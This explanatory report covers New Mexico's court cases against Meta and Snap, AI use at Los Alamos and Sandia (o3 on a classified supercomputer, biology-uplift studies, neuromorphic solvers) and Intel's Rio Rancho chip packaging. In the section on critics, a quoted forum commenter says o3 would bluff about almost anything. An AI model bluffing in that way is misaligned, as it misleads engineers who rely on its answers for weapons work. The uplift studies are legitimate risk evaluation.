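The time limit works out to three hours a day, so it would affect the heaviest users, but most teenagers would never reach it. The top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. These users could switch to TikTok when their time ran out.

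The chatbot order is short. It sets no technical standard and makes no allowance for occasional failures. Because it uses the word "discuss", it could also apply when a mother asks a chatbot what to do about a man who has been grooming her daughter, which Biedscheid surely did not intend. He also wrote that his orders do not apply to WhatsApp, where Meta also offers its AI assistant, so it is unclear whether the restriction applies to teenagers who use the assistant there.

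Nearly all of the protections depend on knowing which users are children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 federal law, restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Biedscheid concluded that he could not order Meta to request personal data from children, even to check their age. Yet he also ordered it to request proof of age from users who appear to be under 13, probably because Meta proposed the measure itself. He called the age checks "far from ideal or sufficient".

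The judge refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure. Meta must instead file public progress reports twice a year. The Associated Press reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the safeguards (*New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, ABC News, 2026).

### Why autoplay and infinite scroll stayed

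Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay and infinite scroll help make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers, but he did not order changes to either feature or to the recommendation algorithms.

He thought that changing them would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because they determine how users see other people's posts. A platform can remove a notification or a like count without altering any post. He also worried that an order against Meta alone could damage its business while teenagers moved to other platforms with the same features. He found the state's requests about the algorithms too vague to enforce. Narayanan had shown that Meta could choose better goals, but a court order would have to specify which goals and how to measure them.

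Meta can argue on appeal that if Section 230 protects infinite scroll from a court order, it should also protect the company from liability for the feature. The state can answer that the nuisance also rests on other conduct, including disclosing risks poorly and recommending children to adults.

Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that she was disappointed these features remained, though she supported hiding the like counts.

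### The suit against Snap

In his 2024 complaint, Torrez accused Snap of designing Snapchat in ways that help predators find children and extort them with sexual images. Investigators had again used a decoy, this time posing as a 14-year-old girl called Heather, and the state said Snapchat recommended dangerous accounts to her.

Snap replied that the investigators had sought out the predators. It said the decoy account first sent friend requests to users whose names plainly advertised a sexual interest, and the recommendations followed from those choices. If that is right, the test is weak evidence of what Snapchat shows an ordinary 14-year-old, though it could still show that a child who adds one predator soon meets others.

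A judge refused to dismiss the suit in April 2025. The ruling did not settle the dispute over the decoy, because at that stage a judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true. The case does not appear to have reached a trial or a settlement since. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled separate claims by two plaintiffs during jury selection in Los Angeles.

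The Meta trial may have helped the state's case against Snap. The state's own representative testified that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, which means threatening to expose someone's sexual images. That testimony supported Meta's argument that others shared the blame, but Torrez can now use it against Snap.

### The $25 billion privacy judgment

The largest judgment against Meta came from a separate case about privacy and other promises to Facebook users of all ages. In September 2026, a jury found that the company had willfully made 26 false statements about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside apps, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. That investigation followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook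 users. The jury counted about 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each would have cost Meta nearly $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that Judge Francis Mathew reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, on October 21. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion and argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw or relied on the statements.

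### The appeals and Torrez's proposals

Meta said in August that it would appeal the child safety ruling. Torrez said in October that Meta had signaled an appeal in the privacy case too. He expects that appeal to take three or four years, while interest accrues at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day.

In the child safety case, the fund may be more vulnerable on appeal than the jury's penalty. Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case of a court creating an abatement fund, and relied on rulings about lead paint in California and opioids in West Virginia. The five-year period for the other orders pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The $942 million is a small burden for Meta, equal to less than six days of its 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

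Torrez wants legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act in the 2027 session. In KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he described it as a statute for "a totally different world". According to the article, he also said the act has not changed since 1970, but the legislature amended it as recently as 2025. His narrower complaint, that the $5,000 cap has not risen with inflation for more than 50 years, is more useful. The cap limited the child safety verdict, because the jury imposed the maximum, but it made no difference in the privacy case, where Mathew imposed about a ninth of the maximum.

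Bills that leading Democrats announced in September would raise the penalties and curb addictive or exploitative tactics, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *High-level New Mexico Democrats push for new social media protection bills* (2026). Torrez also wants a law that uses newer technology to check ages. A 2025 data privacy bill he backed, House Bill 410, failed after the industry lobbying described in Route Fifty's *Big Tech lobbies New Mexico for AG-backed bill* (2025). Representative Serrato sponsored that bill and later carried HB 141.

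A state law could restrict autoplay on every platform at once, which would address Biedscheid's concern about singling out Meta, but it could not override Section 230 or the First Amendment. Torrez has asked Congress to update Section 230 and the 1998 privacy law, but he opposes the federal KIDS Act. A coalition of 43 attorneys general, including Torrez, says the act would weaken the states' power to protect children, according to Cibola Citizen's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Opposes KIDS Act, Pushes for Stronger Online Protections*. They want Congress to impose a duty of care on platforms instead.

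## AI work at Los Alamos, Sandia and Intel's Rio Rancho plant

Los Alamos National Laboratory, northwest of Santa Fe, and Sandia National Laboratories, in Albuquerque, both work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Attorney General Torrez could sue Meta over what it does in New Mexico, but he has no say over how the federal government uses AI at the labs to maintain those weapons. HB 60 would not have covered that work either, because simulating a warhead is not a decision about anyone's job, loan or housing. Intel's plant in Rio Rancho is private, but federal money supported it too.

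### How a commercial model reached a classified computer

Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models, opened in April 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), it has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, which each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Another 920 chips have only ordinary processors. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations a second. That figure must refer to the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, because Vox placed Venado 22nd in the world, and a computer that fast on the standard ranking test would rank higher.

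Researchers used Venado for unclassified science in its first year. One team modeled the forces between atoms in a material. The team's software ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day and trained models on the results without human involvement. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that a new model took less than 24 hours to produce, and that the calculations would otherwise have taken weeks.

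In January 2025 Los Alamos agreed to install one of OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the company would work with Microsoft on the installation. Los Alamos would share the machine running the model with Sandia and with Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California.

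In May 2025, Vox reported, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The lab needed its own copy because a classified network can't reach OpenAI's servers over the internet, as most customers do. The lab moved Venado to a classified network the same year, and o3 was running there by August 28. Vox dates Venado's move to August, while the lab says only that it happened earlier in the year.

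Scientists use the model from their desktops, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The move cut off unclassified projects that had been using the machine.

### What the laboratory does with it

The lab lists plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses. Plutonium forms the core, or "pit", of a nuclear weapon, and it changes as it decays. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since, so it relies on old test data, laboratory experiments and simulation to judge whether an aging weapon will still work. Grider described giving a simulated weapon a defect and blowing it up "1000 different ways".

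Physics programs do that kind of simulation. A language model can help write the programs, search the records or suggest what to simulate next. Los Alamos has also built an AI agent called URSA, which plans experiments, runs simulations and analyzes the results. NVIDIA says URSA runs on Venado. Mike Lang, who directs the lab's National Security AI Office, hopes AI will help improve weapons as well as maintain them. He gave Vox the example of an explosive that does not go off when dropped.

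Use has grown since 2025. In a headline marking a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reports "increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". "Super intelligence" here is probably the government's new term for AI, not a claim that the models surpass humans. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the federal standards agency's general page on AI, now uses the term too.

Los Alamos National Laboratory is adding two larger machines. Mission will do only classified work, and Vision will take over the open science previously done on Venado. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but the lab's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) schedules only Starlight, the first part of Mission, for late 2026, with the rest to follow in 2027 and 2028. The lab says each GPU in the new machines is designed for more than 12 times the AI performance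 of one of Venado's.

### What critics object to

Hardly anyone outside the laboratories can judge how well o3 does this work. The published results come mostly from the year when Venado ran unclassified work, and officials did not let Vox's reporter ask the model questions. Records requests can be slow even for management documents. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* says the group sued the Energy Department to get a study of how the department runs pit production.

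Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that nobody in government is proposing to let AI launch a nuclear weapon (*Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*). He worries more that people will treat AI as an "oracle" when they have to evaluate a possible attack. A commenter replying to Teun van der Weij on an AI safety forum (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*) had a similar concern about o3, saying it would bluff about almost anything, and hoped the lab had used it only for tasks whose answers someone could verify.

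Others object to the speed. In *Letter to the Editor*, Ziomek argues that safety at a weapons laboratory depends on time and careful human judgment, and that AI may miss failing equipment in an old building. She wrote about Livermore, but her argument applies equally to Los Alamos.

Bob Webster, the lab's deputy director of weapons, told Vox, "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," referring to the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, who uses AI to run the lab's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". These replies address the fear of a machine that takes over, but not Lin's concern, because a tool that won't take over can still give a wrong answer that a busy engineer believes. The lab could defend its work better by describing how it checks the model's output, which it could probably do in general terms without revealing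 anything about a weapon.

### Whether AI can teach a novice to do laboratory biology

Los Alamos has published more about its research on the risks of AI. In 2024 it set up a group to assess those risks and began working with OpenAI on biology. Its scientists wanted to know whether a chatbot could give an untrained person practical laboratory skills, which are harder to learn from a book than facts.

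In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited 10 lab employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They asked each to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. The task took three days, and everyone had two attempts.

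| | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day three | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The o1 group's lead was large, but the groups were so small that it could be due to chance. If o1 had made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, dividing the volunteers at random would still have given the o1 group a lead this large about 26% of the time. With the second attempt included, the o1 group's total rose to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

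The scientists' observations may be more useful than the scores. An earlier version of ChatGPT with audio and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model did better, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the results were "consistent with" AI improving skills and that a larger study was needed. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had already made a stronger claim, that the findings show ways AI can raise a novice's skills.

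A larger trial has since found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 novices a series of tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 finished the core steps, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

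### The Genesis Mission

Both New Mexico laboratories have a large role in the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, data and experiments through AI. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. Los Alamos says seven are its own, which would leave six for Sandia. The main funding round in July 2026, which Burt (2026) covered in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, provides $5 billion for the whole national program, not just these 13 projects.

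The department has published 26 challenges for the program, and Scientific American counted seven that concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would use AI to search old weapons data, some of it still in handwritten notes and on film. Another would have AI schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and monitor the results at places like the Los Alamos facility that takes X-ray movies of imploding mock weapon materials. A third aims to speed the handoff from weapons designers to the people who build the weapons, and Ziomek's objection to haste seems strongest here.

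The first product was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories developed with an NNSA plant in Kansas City. They designed it using Venado and Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer and made it with 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) called both flights successful and said that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. The announcement does not identify the traditional project used for comparison or separate the savings due to AI from those due to 3D printing, which could account for much of the difference by itself.

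### Sandia's shared model and brain-inspired computers

In May 2024, before Venado had a chatbot, Sandia gave its staff SandiaAI Chat for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) says no other site in the nuclear weapons complex had offered its employees such a tool.

A chatbot is little help when the useful data is in three places and none of the owners can hand it over. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype that deals with this through federated learning, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*. The usual method works like this:

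1. Each laboratory receives a copy of the same model.
2. It trains the copy on its own data, which never leaves the site.
3. It sends back only the changes to the model's weights.
4. A central computer averages the changes, usually giving more weight to the laboratory with more data, and sends out the improved model for another round.

If one laboratory had 600 records of failed parts and another had 300, the first would count twice as much in the average. The method reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the changes in the weights. The prototype shows that the three laboratories can train a model together, but it does not show whether the shared model is more accurate than one Sandia could train alone.

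Sandia has an unusual AI machine called Hala Point, which Intel built and announced in April 2024. It is a neuromorphic computer, meaning that its design imitates some features of the brain. An ordinary computer uses much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Hala Point reduces that movement by placing memory beside its artificial neurons. Each neuron sends a signal, or "spike", only when its input passes a threshold, and idle neurons use little power. The machine has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips and about 1.15 billion neurons. It is roughly the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts, about as much as two hair dryers.

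Sandia researchers Theilman and Aimone found a way to use neuromorphic chips for the exact mathematics of weapons engineering, though the chips seem badly suited to it. Their paper, *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware* (2025), starts with a standard engineering method that divides an object into a mesh of small pieces and solves an equation at each point.

When the edges of a metal plate are held at fixed temperatures and the heat has settled, the temperature at each point of a regular grid is the average of its four neighbors. If the neighbors are at 20, 20, 40 and 40 degrees and the current estimate is 26, the estimate is 4 degrees too low. In Theilman and Aimone's design, a small group of neurons represents each point. An error like this makes some of the neurons fire, which raises the estimate and also affects the neighboring points. The spiking continues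 until the errors are small across the plate.

They tested the design on Loihi 2 chips with the Poisson equation, which describes phenomena such as heat flow and electric fields. It reached useful accuracy, and adding processor cores sped up the work almost in proportion. Engineers do not have to trust a trained model, because the connections between the neurons come directly from the equations. This partly answers the worry about AI that bluffs, but only for problems that engineers can already write as equations. Conventional computers still give more precise answers, so the case for the neuromorphic version depends mainly on how much energy it saves on large problems.

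Sandia is also looking for partners outside the weapons complex. It signed a five-year agreement with the University of Michigan to share facilities and federal funding for quantum and AI research (Horwath, 2026, *Sandia Labs partners with University of Michigan on quantum, AI research*).

### What Intel does in Rio Rancho

Intel's main AI work in New Mexico is packaging. Fab 9, which opened in Rio Rancho in January 2024, joins finished pieces of silicon into a single processor, with dense connections between the pieces.

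AI processors need this partly because of their size. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimeters at once, and a large chip is also more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a factory leaves one fatal defect, on average, in every 10 square centimeters of silicon. If the defects fall at random, the share of good chips is e^(−area/10), with the area in square centimeters:

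- one chip of 8 square centimeters: e^(−0.8), or 45% good;
- one chip of 2 square centimeters: e^(−0.2), or 82% good.

A company that splits the large design into four small chips can test each one and throw away only the bad ones. It can also make each part with the process that suits it best, and put memory right next to the processor. The GPUs in Venado, which Intel did not make, have stacks of memory in the same package to keep the memory close to the processor.

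Intel joins chips in two main ways. EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) places chips side by side and connects them through fine wires in a sliver of silicon, which is buried in the package beneath the edges where the chips meet. Foveros stacks chips on a base chip, so signals travel up and down.

Stacking allows denser connections. The first version of EMIB spaced its contacts 55 microns apart, so about 330 fit in a square millimeter. Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors use Foveros with contacts 36 microns apart, so about 770 fit. But heat from the lower chip in a stack has to escape through the chips above it, and the base chip has to extend under everything that sits on it. EMIB needs extra silicon only where two chips meet, so it suits very wide processors surrounded by memory. Designers can also combine the two methods, as Intel did to join 47 active pieces of silicon in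 its Ponte Vecchio GPU.

### The money and the jobs

Intel announced in May 2021 that it would spend $3.5 billion to equip Rio Rancho for advanced packaging. It promised at least 700 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs. In November 2024 the Commerce Department finalized an award to Intel of up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Up to $500 million of this was for New Mexico, about a seventh of Intel's planned spending there. The department expected the site to become the country's largest for advanced packaging once in full production.

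The 700 jobs at Fab 9 do not necessarily mean that Intel employs more people in the state overall, because the company has also made cuts elsewhere. In July 2025 it said it would shrink its core workforce to about 75,000 by the end of the year.

The award itself changed a month later. Intel had by then received $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants nationwide, and its announcement did not give a figure for New Mexico. The government agreed to take Intel shares in return for the $5.7 billion it had not yet paid, along with $3.2 billion from a separate program for secure military chips:

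$8.9 billion ÷ $20.47 per share ≈ 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company

Before this, Intel was paid only when its projects reached milestones. The new agreement dropped those milestones and gave Intel the $5.7 billion sooner. The $500 million is therefore best understood as what the Commerce Department planned to spend on Rio Rancho in 2024, not as an amount the plant is known to have received.
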